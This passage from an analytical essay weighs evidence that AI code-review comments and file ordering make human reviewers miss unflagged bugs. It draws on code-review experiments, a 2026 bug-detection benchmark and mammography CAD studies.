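A tool can also warn reviewers that a change is risky without identifying a specific fault. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, tested a prototype called Gherald, which shows how often a file or method has changed, how many bugs it has had, and how much experience the change's author has with the project. Without this information, a reviewer might approve a ten-line fix because it is small, unaware that the file has a history of bugs and that the fix's author has never worked on it.

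The experiment split 48 participants into two groups, one using Gherald and the other reviewing code as usual. The Gherald group judged the riskiness of changes better and found significantly more of the known defects, though not significantly faster. This is a better result than reviewers got with GPT-4's comments. One possible explanation is that a history of past bugs shows reviewers where to search but leaves the searching to them, so they have less reason to think that somebody has already done it. But reviewers using Gherald could find more defects overall and still miss more in code with a clean history, just as an average can hide a loss in mammography. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many defects each group found in the files and methods that looked safe.

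Data from working projects do not yet show whether automated comments make reviewers miss unflagged faults. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after GitHub projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, maintainers, the people who look after a project, reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. The extra reading might leave them less time for unflagged code, but these counts do not show which faults they missed.

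Tufano and colleagues' experiment therefore remains the main controlled evidence on AI review comments, despite its age. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), which tests how well AI agents detect bugs, still cites it as the reason to be wary of trusting AI reviews too much.

Some narrowing may also be deliberate. *Level Up!* describes AI as moving human reviewers towards broad questions, such as whether a change is well designed and does what its author intended. Reviewers who deliberately leave bug-hunting to the machine will miss more of the bugs it doesn't flag. A team might accept that in return for better judgement on design, but it should know how many bugs the machine leaves unflagged. An experiment that counts only seeded bugs would measure the increase in missed bugs but not the improvement in design judgement.

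### Showing the AI review last

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code and submit their own comments before seeing the AI's review. This would turn the flags into second-reader prompts.

The earlier calculation indicates what this might achieve. If developers searched as well as they do unaided and then accepted every correct flag from GPT-4, they would report 71%, 63% or 55% of the seeded issues under the assumptions in the table's first, second and third rows, respectively. Developers who had the AI's review from the start reported 50%. The gain is largest when people can find much of what the AI misses, and showing the AI's review first also does the most harm in that case.

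The researchers did not test the proposal, and the timing experiments in mammography are a reason for caution, since readers sometimes searched less thoroughly when they knew that marks were coming. A code reviewer who expects a list of bugs in a few minutes is tempted to do the same. Tufano and colleagues also accept that the arrangement would not save time, and suggest justifying AI review by more thorough inspection instead.

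Developers may resist that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial of two versions of an AI review tool at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One presented its review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred getting the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This is understandable, because a summary and a list of problems make unfamiliar code easier to approach, but we can't tell from their preference which version helped them find more faults.

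Spadini and colleagues raise a different objection to hiding comments. Reviewers who can't see each other's comments report the same bugs twice and learn less from one another. They would accept these drawbacks only if comments had a strong harmful effect, and they found none. The drawbacks are smaller for an AI's review, which the software can withhold from one reader and then show in full. But a team that hid every comment would also lose the reminder that helped developers find the second null bug, unless reviewers went back through the code after reading the comments.

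Alternatively, a developer could run the AI review on a change and fix what it finds before asking a colleague to look. Tufano and colleagues mention this use but did not study it. The colleague would then see no flags drawing attention to particular lines. But if the colleague knew the change had passed an AI review, the whole diff would be like an unmarked mammogram, and most of its remaining faults would be ones the AI had missed.

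Hiding the flags would not give reviewers a neutral starting point either, because review software still has to show the files in some order.

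## What studies of review order show

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically by path, the folder names that locate each file. A change to "org/Controller.java" therefore comes before one to "org/Model.java", regardless of which matters more. A reviewer who starts at the top and gradually loses concentration will read the earlier files more carefully than the later ones, even though nobody designed the order to point out faults.

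A file's place in an alphabetical list can affect how much attention reviewers give it but, unlike a flag, does not reflect a judgement about the code. Studies of order can therefore show what reviewers miss when their attention shifts but they have no machine verdict to trust. They also matter for the design of AI review tools, since a tool that puts flagged files first moves the unflagged ones towards the end.

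### Whether reviewers follow the list

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, analysed logs of 292 reviews at a software company in 2016. Reviewers started with the first file in the list in 53% of the reviews, although half of the reviews covered more than 11 files. After that, only 37% of their moves between files went to the next file in the list.

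Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, reconstructed the order in which reviewers commented on 23,241 pull requests. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back at least once to comment on a file higher in the list. In about a fifth of this subset, the reviewer worked strictly from the largest change to the smallest. In 29% of the pull requests in this subset that contained both tests and production code (the code that users run), the reviewer commented on all the test files first.

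A review counted as non-alphabetical if the reviewer even once commented on a file that came earlier in the alphabet than the previous one, which becomes more likely as the number of files grows. Someone who commented on three files in random order would do this at least once five times out of six. But in reviews with comments on many files, the overall sequence was closer to alphabetical. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers fall back on the tool's alphabetical order when there is a lot to read.

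Reviewers who commented on files out of alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of them, compared with 39.0% for those who kept to alphabetical order. Choosing their own order may have made them more thorough, or commenting on more files may have given them more chances to return to an earlier file and break the alphabetical order. The order of comments also doesn't always match the order of reading, because some people read everything once before they write anything.

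### Fewer comments further down

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, of which 26,685 had comments from human reviewers. In pull requests with two to ten files, later files tended to receive fewer comments. The rank correlation was −0.203, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was −0.152 when the researchers counted only comments on the code as first submitted.

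They then estimated separately how a file's position related to its odds of receiving any comment and to the number it received if it had at least one. They allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test, because test files tend to come late in alphabetical order and attract few comments. Their estimates imply that a file at the bottom of the list has up to 29% lower odds of receiving any comment than a similar file at the top. If it does receive comments, it gets up to 17% fewer.

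Shape of Code's blog post *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalyses the data and estimates that comments decline by about 16% with each successive file in pull requests with at least one comment. At that rate, the fifth file would receive half as many comments as the first. The model explained 36% of the variation in comments, and its author calls it a rough guide.

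Files near the top may receive more comments for reasons other than attention. A reviewer who sees the same problem in several files may mention it only in the first. Fregnan and colleagues found this in eight of 100 pull requests they checked by hand. File names also reflect what the files do, so files that come early in the alphabet may need more discussion.

The pattern also appears in commercial software. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023), Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues studied 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a program for writing code, and found a correlation of −0.121 between a file's position and the comments it received. They then calculated where the commented files would have been if the tool had listed files with the most changed lines first.

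They scored each review by the position of the first file with a comment, giving 1 if it was at the top, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average was 0.538 in alphabetical order and 0.560 in order of size, a significant but very small improvement. Random order would have scored 0.491. The comparison was biased against size order because the reviewers had seen the files listed alphabetically, which had probably drawn some of their comments towards the top of that list. But nobody reviewed code in size order, and a comment on a file does not mean the file contained a fault.

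### Two planted defects

Fregnan's team ran an experiment with 106 developers to test whether a file's position affects what reviewers miss. Each developer reviewed a change containing five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a planted defect that the participants did not know about. The researchers randomly assigned each developer to one of two versions of the change, which had these two files in opposite positions. They renamed the files so that the list stayed alphabetical in both versions.

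One defect was a corner case. According to its documentation, a function should give a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one branch of a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then doubled it.

| Developers who found the defect | File first | File last | Difference (points) |
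|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | −25 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | −9 |
| Both defects combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) | −17 |

The difference was significant for the corner case (p = 0.011) but not for the missing break (p = 0.346). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the corner case takes more effort to find because the reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation, whereas a missing break is a familiar pattern. One participant who found the missing break said they had learned to look for it after making the same mistake.

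That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that position matters more for one defect than for the other. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 43-point loss to a 6-point loss for the corner case, and from a 28-point loss to a 10-point gain for the missing break. These intervals overlap widely, and a direct comparison of the two effects gives a p-value of about 0.25.

The combined result is more informative, because every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last. Thirty-four people found only the defect in the first file, 16 found only the one in the last, 26 found both and 30 found neither. If position made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 16 would occur less than 2% of the time. This is good evidence that order can affect detection as well as comments. But the three middle files had no defects, so we can't tell whether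 reviewers did unusually well at the top of the list or unusually badly at the bottom.

#### What "64% lower odds" means

Fregnan and colleagues report that developers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when it came last. Odds are the number of people who found a defect divided by the number who did not:

- file first: 34/22 = 1.55
- file last: 18/32 = 0.56

The odds of finding the defect fell by 64%, but the probability fell by 41%, from 61% to 36%. If the probability had fallen by 64%, about 11 of the 50 developers would have found the defect, instead of 18. Odds and probabilities are nearly the same for rare events, but they differ a lot for something that about half of people do.

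Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) write in *Does Order Matter?* that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected than bugs in the last. But the 64% was a reduction in the odds of detection, and it applied to only one of the two defects, the corner case. Developers were 69% more likely to find that defect when it was in the first file rather than the last. For both defects together, they were 43% more likely to find the one in the first file.

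#### Time on screen and what participants believed

The first file was on participants' screens for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09 minutes, 29% less. The difference appeared in both versions of the experiment, so it did not depend on where each defect was placed. Time on screen is only a rough measure of attention, because the software recorded which files were visible, not where people looked. People may also have kept the first file on screen while they worked out what the change was about.

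Afterwards, the researchers showed participants both defects and asked whether position had affected their chances of finding them. For the corner case, 73% said it had not, and 76% said the same for the missing break. Most of them may have been right about themselves. Judging by the other group's results, about 20 of the 32 developers who missed the corner case in the last file would have missed it in the first file too. The other 12 or so had no way of knowing that they would have found it there. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers that Rahman and colleagues summarise, 63.9% were concerned or unsure about whether the default order made them miss bugs.

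Shape of Code also reanalysed the experiment and found that having the defect in the first file helped about as much as three more years of Java experience. It calls the effects tiny, because the statistical model explained almost none of the variation in who found the defects. Both descriptions fit the data. In the combined figures, position accounts for about 3% of the variation, and most of the variation comes from differences between people and from luck. A loss of 17 points in detection would still matter to a team that reviews hundreds of changes.

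### Bug fixes after the review

Rahman and colleagues looked for the same effect in real projects. They analysed 330,343 pull requests with at least two files, from 182 projects in five programming languages, and asked whether files lower in the list were more likely to need a bug fix afterwards. The share of files that needed one rose from 56.7% in position 1 to 61.5% in position 30.

These percentages depend on an unusual measure of bugs. The researchers looked at the next pull request that changed each file. If it did so in a commit (a saved set of changes) whose description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", they concluded that the earlier review had probably missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 57.5% of the 756,814 files.

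That is far too high to be a believable rate of missed bugs. The researchers counted only files that somebody changed again, which leaves out files that needed no further work. A later fix may also address a bug that predated the reviewed change, or a requirement that arose afterwards. Two evaluators checked 384 commit descriptions and confirmed that the keywords reliably identify bug fixes, but they did not check whether the earlier reviewer could have found those bugs. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure a proxy.

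The rise of 4.8 points can also be explained more simply by pull request size than by tired reviewers. Every pull request has a first file, but only those with at least 30 files have a thirtieth, so the comparison is between pull requests of all sizes and very large ones. The rate of later fixes was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for those with more than 20. Files in position 30 were therefore only about two points above the average for large pull requests.

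None of the team's statistical models included both position and size, or adjusted for each file's complexity. Even without these adjustments, the correlation between position and later fixes was only 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. With so many files, even a correlation this small is statistically significant. The results are compatible with a harmful effect of position but add little to the evidence for one.

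#### Comments and later fixes

Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered by 8.7% the odds that a given file received a comment. This figure concerns the number of files, not a file's position in the list. Comments per file would fall in longer lists even if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on every pull request, but the result suggests that reviewers of large changes leave more files without comment.

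Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a review comment than other files, after the researchers adjusted for the size of the pull request. They call this an "attention-effectiveness gap" and warn teams not to treat comments as proof of a good review.

The warning is sensible, but the result does not show that reviewers' attention fails to prevent bugs. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which need more fixes whatever reviewers do. The count of later fixes also leaves out bugs that the author corrected in response to a comment before the change was added to the program. To measure the benefit of attention, the team would have had to compare equally risky files that received different amounts of it.

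### Reading the tests first

Some reviewers also change the order on purpose, reading the tests before the production code because tests describe what the code should do. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, studied this practice with 92 developers, who reviewed one or two changes to a small open-source program. The review software showed either the tests or the production code first, and participants pressed a button to switch to the other. A third version showed only the production code.

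| Average share of seeded faults found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability issues in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability issues in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |

Developers who saw the tests first found significantly more of the bugs in the tests and significantly fewer of the maintainability issues in the production code than developers who saw the production code first. No other difference between the two groups was significant, including the difference in time.

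The group that saw only production code provides a baseline that the experiment with five files lacked. Compared with that group, developers who read the tests first found ten percentage points fewer of the production code's maintainability issues, while those who read the production code first did no worse. For these issues, at least, reading the production code second seems to have hurt detection, and reading it first brought no clear benefit.

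Spadini and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.29 for these issues, using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. They describe this as "71% fewer chances" of finding one, which again treats odds as probabilities. The share that developers found fell from 18% to 8%, a relative drop of 56%.

Reading the tests first affects where reviewers direct their attention, but it also gives them information about what the production code should do. That information may have helped them find bugs in the production code even though they read it second, so the experiment can't show how much of the result comes from order alone. Whether reading the tests first is worthwhile depends on whether a team cares more about finding bugs in its tests or about keeping its code easy to maintain.

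### Fatigue, memory and trust in the order

Reviewers may tire before they reach the last file. A developer surveyed by Spadini and colleagues said that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get". *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports a 2019 experiment in which 50 developers reviewed a small change and then two large ones, whose order varied. On average, they spent 30 minutes on the first large change and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0.

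This could be fatigue, but it could also be boredom or a wish to finish. The shorter review also didn't make every kind of defect harder to find. One of the large changes contained two places where the programmer had passed values to a function in the wrong order. When that change came first, nine of 25 developers found one of these defects and eight found the other. When it came second, the counts were ten and eight of 25.

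Another possibility is that details from the first few files fill up a reviewer's working memory, the short-term memory used for thinking. Baum and colleagues measured this capacity in 45 of their participants. Those with more capacity tended to find more of the defects that require combining information from several parts of the code (rank correlation 0.24), but not more of the other defects (−0.01). The corner case in the five-file experiment was in one short function, directly below the documentation it contradicted, so limited memory is a doubtful explanation for the clearest effect of position.

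If memory matters, keeping related pieces of code together should help. Baum and colleagues tested this by arranging the large changes in orders that their theory predicted would be good or bad. When they kept each file in one piece, developers found a median of 8.7 defects per hour in the good order and 5.5 in the bad one, but this comparison included only 18 people and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). When the orders could mix pieces of different files, the good order had a higher median (9.4 against 7.0) but a slightly lower average (9.4 against 9.8). The team had planned for at least 60 participants and considers the results inconclusive.

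Reviewers might also stop looking carefully once they have found something. Fregnan's experiment showed little sign of this. Half of the developers who found the corner case also found the missing break, compared with 44% of those who missed the corner case. This comparison could miss such an effect, though, because skilled reviewers are more likely to find both defects.

Reviewers could also assume that a tool puts the most important files first. This seems unlikely to explain much when the list is alphabetical, since most developers know that the order is arbitrary. Rahman and colleagues summarise a survey in which only 10.2% of developers considered alphabetical order the best. Two developers whom Spadini's team interviewed said they follow the tool's order to be sure that they have looked at every file. Trust in the order would matter much more if an AI had sorted the files by how suspicious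 they looked.

### Putting flagged files first

A simple calculation shows what such sorting would do if position were all that mattered. Suppose that a change has *n* files and that detection falls by the same amount, *d*, with each step down the list. A tool flags *k* of the files, and those files contain a share *s* of the faults. Compared with a random order, moving them to the top raises them by an average of (n − k)/2 places and lowers the others by k/2 places. The share of all faults that reviewers find then changes by

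**d[s(n − k) − (1 − s)k]/2 = d(sn − k)/2**

This is positive if *s* is greater than *k*/*n*, that is, if the flagged files contain more than their share of the faults, as they should with any useful tool.

In the combined results for the two planted defects, detection fell by 17 points over five files, or about 4.25 points per step. If the tool flags one file that contains half of the faults, and reviewers therefore read it early, they would find 8.5 points more of the faults in that file and about two points fewer in the other four, for a net gain of about three points. The gain in the flagged file would include faults that the tool missed. This calculation assumes an even decline, which nobody has tested, but it suggests that in a short list, a lower position alone would only slightly reduce detection in the unflagged files.

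The loss could be much larger if reviewers know why those files are at the bottom. A low position would then be a sign, like a low risk score in MASAI, that there is probably nothing to find. Some reviewers might stop partway down the list, which they have less reason to do when the order is alphabetical.

None of these studies separates the influence of review order from that of machine prompts. Fregnan, Baum and Spadini, each with colleagues, changed the order without flagging anything, while Tufano and colleagues supplied AI comments without changing the order. An experiment by Olewicki and colleagues, described by Bouraffa and colleagues, comes closest to combining the two. A model predicted which files would need comments or revisions, and the review tool placed those files first. The 29 experienced reviewers wrote 23% more comments than they did with the usual order and were somewhat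 better at identifying the files that needed attention.

That result is encouraging for sorting by predicted risk. But the totals could hide a loss on files that the model wrongly placed near the bottom. The experiment also compared the new order with the usual one, not with an alphabetical list that showed the same predictions as flags, so it can't separate the effect of reading a file late from that of believing the file is safe.

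## How far results from reading images apply to reading code

The experiments on code review are too few and too small to show how many bugs people miss because an AI left them unflagged. A team that wants an estimate has to decide how much of the evidence from mammography applies to code. Some differences between the two tasks make such misses less likely in code, others make them more likely, and much depends on which bugs the AI fails to flag.

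*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has the best current data on how often AI reviewers catch the bugs that people catch and the bugs that people miss. Its benchmark contains 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were reported and fixed later. AI agents reviewed each original change without knowing that it contained a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

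### Seeing a fault and understanding it

Someone reading a mammogram can miss a faint cancer by never looking directly at it. A wrong line of code is as easy to see as a right one, and the difficulty is working out what it does. AI models have the same difficulty. Six leading models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of their runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%.

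This difference suggests that marks cause fewer extra misses in code than in images. In Drew and colleagues' letter experiments, marks made people miss significantly more unmarked targets only when the targets were hard to notice. A flag on one hunk of code doesn't make the next hunk harder to see.

Understanding takes effort, though, and people can look at everything while thinking less about it. The students who corrected a letter or prescribed drugs could read everything they needed, yet they missed more errors when the software did not flag them. Although legible code protects against distraction, a reviewer may likewise read an unflagged function without working through the unusual inputs.

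### One rare fault or several common ones

Fewer than 1% of women at a screening have cancer, so a radiologist who trusts an unmarked mammogram is nearly always right. Bugs in code changes are surely far more common. Suppose that one change in five contains a bug and that the AI catches 71.9% of them. If the AI never flagged correct code, 6.6% of the changes it left unflagged would contain a bug, and false alarms would raise that share. By the earlier estimate, only about 0.15% of the mammograms that the older CAD tool left unmarked came from women with cancer.

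A reviewer who assumes that unmarked code has no faults should therefore be proved wrong more often, and may learn from it. It is also unusual for a change to get no comments, since Opus 5 made about six per change in the benchmark. People also miss common targets less often than rare ones. For these reasons, machine prompts are less likely to make people miss unmarked faults in code than in images.

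However, missing an unmarked fault may matter more in code review, because one change can contain several bugs. When a radiologist recalls a woman because of one marked spot, further tests may reveal a second, unmarked cancer, but a programmer who fixes a flagged bug may leave another in the same change. Some measures of AI review do not capture this problem. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlight, a Meta tool that picks out the few parts of a diff that most need human attention. In one of the paper's tests, the tool passes if at least one of its top five findings is on a real defect, so leaving a second defect unflagged would not change the result. The researchers also measure the share of all known issues that the tool finds.

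### A mark or an explanation

Unlike a CAD prompt, an AI reviewer's comment usually explains the supposed problem, so the human reviewer can judge whether it is a false alarm. The comment may also help people find bugs it doesn't flag, as a comment about one missing value did in Spadini and colleagues' experiment.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) highlighted parts of changes in a review tool without giving reasons, and 48 of the 55 pieces of feedback were negative. One source of confusion was that a highlight could mark code that made the change look safer rather than riskier. The sample was small and self-selected, but the confusion is easy to understand.

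*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can often check a comment by reading the line it refers to, but has to review the code from scratch to check whether a comment is missing. By this reasoning, explanations should protect people from wrong comments much better than from missing ones.

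An AI reviewer can also state that faulty code is correct. In one benchmark change, the description and a code comment stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it. Every model endorsed the faulty code. In another change, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Such an endorsement is probably worse than no comment on the code, as the written all-clears were in the mammogram experiments.

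An AI reviewer sometimes describes a defect in its comments but approves the patch anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models and found that the small model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at one setting, but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person could have caught these 16 by reading the comments, but not by looking only at the approval. Whether explanations raise or lower the loss therefore depends on what they contain and whether anyone reads them.

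### A fault in one place or in several

A cancer has a location, so a prompt can point to it, but many bugs arise from how changed lines interact with code elsewhere. Only 46.1% of the benchmark's open-source bugs were visible in the diff alone. The figure was 22.8% for another 800 bugs that the researchers collected from two very large private repositories at one company. After adjustment for the size and type of the change, the agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff.

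The bugs that AI leaves unflagged are therefore often ones that nobody could find by reading a single hunk. People struggle with them too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a study that found defects are hard to find when the necessary information is spread throughout the software. If a reviewer would have missed such a bug anyway, the AI's failure to flag it does not make the review worse.

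A reviewer who knows the project can miss a serious fault by looking no further than the diff. A developer interviewed for *Level Up!* described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but would have changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the fix had gone in. Someone who knows the surrounding code might foresee such an effect, but only by thinking beyond the diff, and it is easy to skip that step when the review looks finished. Scattered faults therefore make prompts more likely to cause misses by experienced reviewers and less likely to cause them by newcomers.

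Some faults have no location because they consist of something missing. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the files in which programmers write instructions for coding agents. The best of the three reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed. Objections that something was missing made up 24.6% of people's comments but 5.4% of the AI's. These files are mostly prose, so the result doesn't give a catch rate for code. It does show that people should not assume nothing is missing just because an AI reviewer reports no omissions.

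### Running the code

A code reviewer can often check a doubt by running the program within minutes, whereas a radiologist has to recall the woman for more tests. Prompts should therefore be less likely to make code reviewers miss unmarked faults. In the benchmark, Opus 5 tested one change on nine archived web pages and found that it worked on only two. But only about 8% of the agents' steps executed any code.

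Reviewers who can run the code may not do so. The students in the prescribing experiment missed most of the unflagged errors even though they could look up any drug. Reviewers also need an idea of what to test, which a flag gives them only for the code it marks. Being able to run code should therefore help them reject wrong flags more than it helps them find unflagged bugs, unless they choose their tests before they see the AI's review.

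### How much attention reviewers have to spare

Reviewers short of time have more reason to rely on flags to choose where to look. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed 2,135 open-source repositories, most of them from AI developers. In early 2024, human reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with traces of AI authorship and to 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention".

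Much of the drop in comments per line comes from longer changes. In the monthly figures, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 770 for changes with traces of AI and 600 for those without. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may have read less carefully, but AI reviewers may also have already raised some of the problems, or the extra lines may have needed less discussion. The data don't show what caused the decline or separate reviewers who had AI comments from those who didn't.

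*Level Up!* surveyed code reviewers about their own experience, putting each question to only some of them. Of those asked, 57% said they had used AI comments to understand a change or guide their attention. 54% said that at least half the time the AI's comments missed some important issues, and 46% said that at least half the time they worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The researchers collected helpful strategies for every other major challenge of AI review but found none for over-reliance. They want tools that direct attention to risky code, but warn that such tools could make reviewers worse at finding defects on their own.

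Many reviewers in the survey don't regard an AI's review as complete, but that may not protect them from missing the faults it leaves unmarked. The students in the cockpit experiment relied on their display even though they underestimated how often it announced events. In the survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but nobody counted the faults they had missed.

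The WirelessCar experiment in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* has the same limitation. Most of its ten developers preferred to get the AI's review at the start rather than ask for help when they wanted it. The researchers had offered help on request partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that highlighted lines could lead reviewers to overlook other areas. One developer feared that concentrating on the AI's suggestions would mean missing something else. Another guessed that a team that misses ten issues today might miss two with the tool, which could be true even if the first developer is right.

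Developers found the review at the start especially helpful for large changes. The benchmark's agents caught fewer bugs in large changes, so reviewers may rely on AI most where it leaves more bugs unflagged.

### How large a loss would cancel the gain

The benchmark shows which bugs human reviewers caught and which of those the AI would have flagged, so it supplies the unaided detection rates that the accounting inequality needs. With 500 bugs in each half, Opus 5 flagged 398 that reviewers had caught and 321 that they had missed. Reviewers alone therefore found 398 of the 719 flagged bugs (55.4%) and 102 of the 281 unflagged ones (36.3%). The AI's review brings a net gain if

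**0.719(m − 0.554) > 0.281(0.363 − u)**

where *m* and *u* are the shares of flagged and unflagged bugs that people find when they have the review. Each point gained on flagged bugs offsets a loss of about 2.6 points on unflagged ones.

If reviewers accepted every correct flag, *m* would be 1 and the left side would be 0.321. The loss on unflagged bugs would have to reach 114 points to cancel that, which is impossible because reviewers found only 36% of those bugs to begin with. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' study kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. If reviewers accepted correct flags at that rate, the loss would still have to be 86 points.

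The same calculation gives a different answer for Claude Opus 4.6, as the table shows. The researchers compare this model, from February 2026, with Opus 5, from July. Without AI, reviewers found 500 of the 1,000 bugs.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs flagged | 478 | 719 |
| Unflagged bugs that people found alone | 204 of 522 (39%) | 102 of 281 (36%) |
| Total if people accept all correct flags and search as before | 682 | 821 |
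| Total if people accept all correct flags and find nothing else | 478 | 719 |
| Loss that cancels the gain if people accept all correct flags | 35 points | More than they can lose |
| Loss that cancels the gain if people accept 89% of them | 25 points | More than they can lose |

A loss of 25 points, as large as the one in the letter experiment, could have eliminated the benefit of the February model. Reviewers using the July model would still find more bugs than they did alone, even if they stopped searching altogether, as long as they accepted at least 70% of the correct flags.

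These totals depend on the researchers' decision to collect equal numbers of bugs that reviewers caught and missed. The conclusion about Opus 5 is not very sensitive to that decision. If reviewers accept every correct flag, relying completely on the AI catches more bugs than unaided review, as long as unaided reviewers would catch less than about 76% of them. However, the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, and the AI's catch rate on those is unknown.

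Large private repositories are a more serious exception, because agents performed up to 25.5% worse on them. If that figure is in percentage points and applies to Opus 5, its catch rate would be about 46%, close to the February model's rate on open-source code. A large loss could then matter again. The inequality also counts every bug equally, although human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems and agents were better at catching severe bugs.

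### What changes as the tools improve

With the February model, a reviewer who relied completely on the AI would have missed 204 more bugs per 1,000 than a careful reviewer who used the same flags. With the July model, the difference would have been 102. People caught nearly the same share of unflagged bugs with both models, so the better model did not leave only bugs that people can't find either.

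Human code reviewers and AI also overlap less in what they miss than radiologists and CAD did. In the benchmark, the odds that human reviewers had caught a bug were 2.2 times as high if Opus 5 flagged it. In the British mammography trial, the odds that an unaided reader recalled a cancer were about eight times as high if the tool had marked it correctly. The comparison is rough, because the trial measured single readers and the benchmark counts bugs noticed by any reviewer of the change. But it suggests that it is still worthwhile for code reviewers to look for bugs themselves.

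That search is becoming less likely to find a bug, though. In the invented example where one change in five contains a bug, 11.5% of the changes that the February model passed without comment would contain one, compared with 6.6% for the July model. A reviewer who carefully checked 15 changes that the July model passed would find about one bug at best, and it would be natural to check the next 15 less carefully.

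Better tools reduce the number of bugs people miss because of the prompts only if this effect is not too strong. If people's detection rate on the February model's 522 unflagged bugs fell by ten percentage points, they would miss 52 more bugs. For the July model to cause as many extra misses, the fall would have to be nearly twice as large, at 19 points. If a future tool left only 100 bugs unflagged and people could still find 36% of them alone, even complete reliance on the tool would add only 36 misses.

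Reviewers may also lose the ability to find bugs that AI leaves unflagged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' online discussions, proposes that automating review deprives people of the practice that maintains their skills. If so, reviewers would also find fewer bugs when working without AI. A comparison of reviewers with and without AI would then show a smaller loss, even though more unflagged bugs were getting through.

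### Whether to presume a loss

The argument for presuming that prompts make reviewers miss unmarked faults in code is that aids have had this effect in flight monitoring, prescribing and proofreading, none of which involve looking for faint shadows in an image. Like code review, these tasks depend on routine checking that an aid seems to make unnecessary. On this view, anyone who thinks programmers are different should have to show it, particularly since a team can guard against the effect with little effort by having someone read important changes before seeing the flags.

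Some practical advice on code review already relies on evidence from other fields. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its guidance on time pressure on a pathology experiment and its guidance on keeping skills on a 1983 paper about industrial automation. It acknowledges that it applies the industrial evidence to code review by analogy.

Sceptics can reply that there is no single result to apply to code, since the loss ranged from two to 38 points in the experiments compared earlier. Comments on code come with explanations, bugs are common enough to keep reviewers alert, and the one experiment that directly counted unflagged bugs found no significant loss. Help from a machine might even improve the search for unflagged bugs. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (2018) argues that reviewing less code reduces mental load and so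 raises the chance of finding problems in the rest. An unaided first reading also takes time, and some teams already have more changes than they can review.

The argument about mental load is plausible, but it holds only if reviewers spend the attention they save on unflagged code. Longer changes and fewer comments on each one are little evidence that they do. It is therefore reasonable to presume that machine prompts make code reviewers miss some unflagged faults, but not to estimate how many from mammography results. The presumption is strongest when a reviewer who knows the project receives a long AI review that ends in approval. It is weaker when the AI leaves a short comment naming a kind of bug the reviewer can look for elsewhere.
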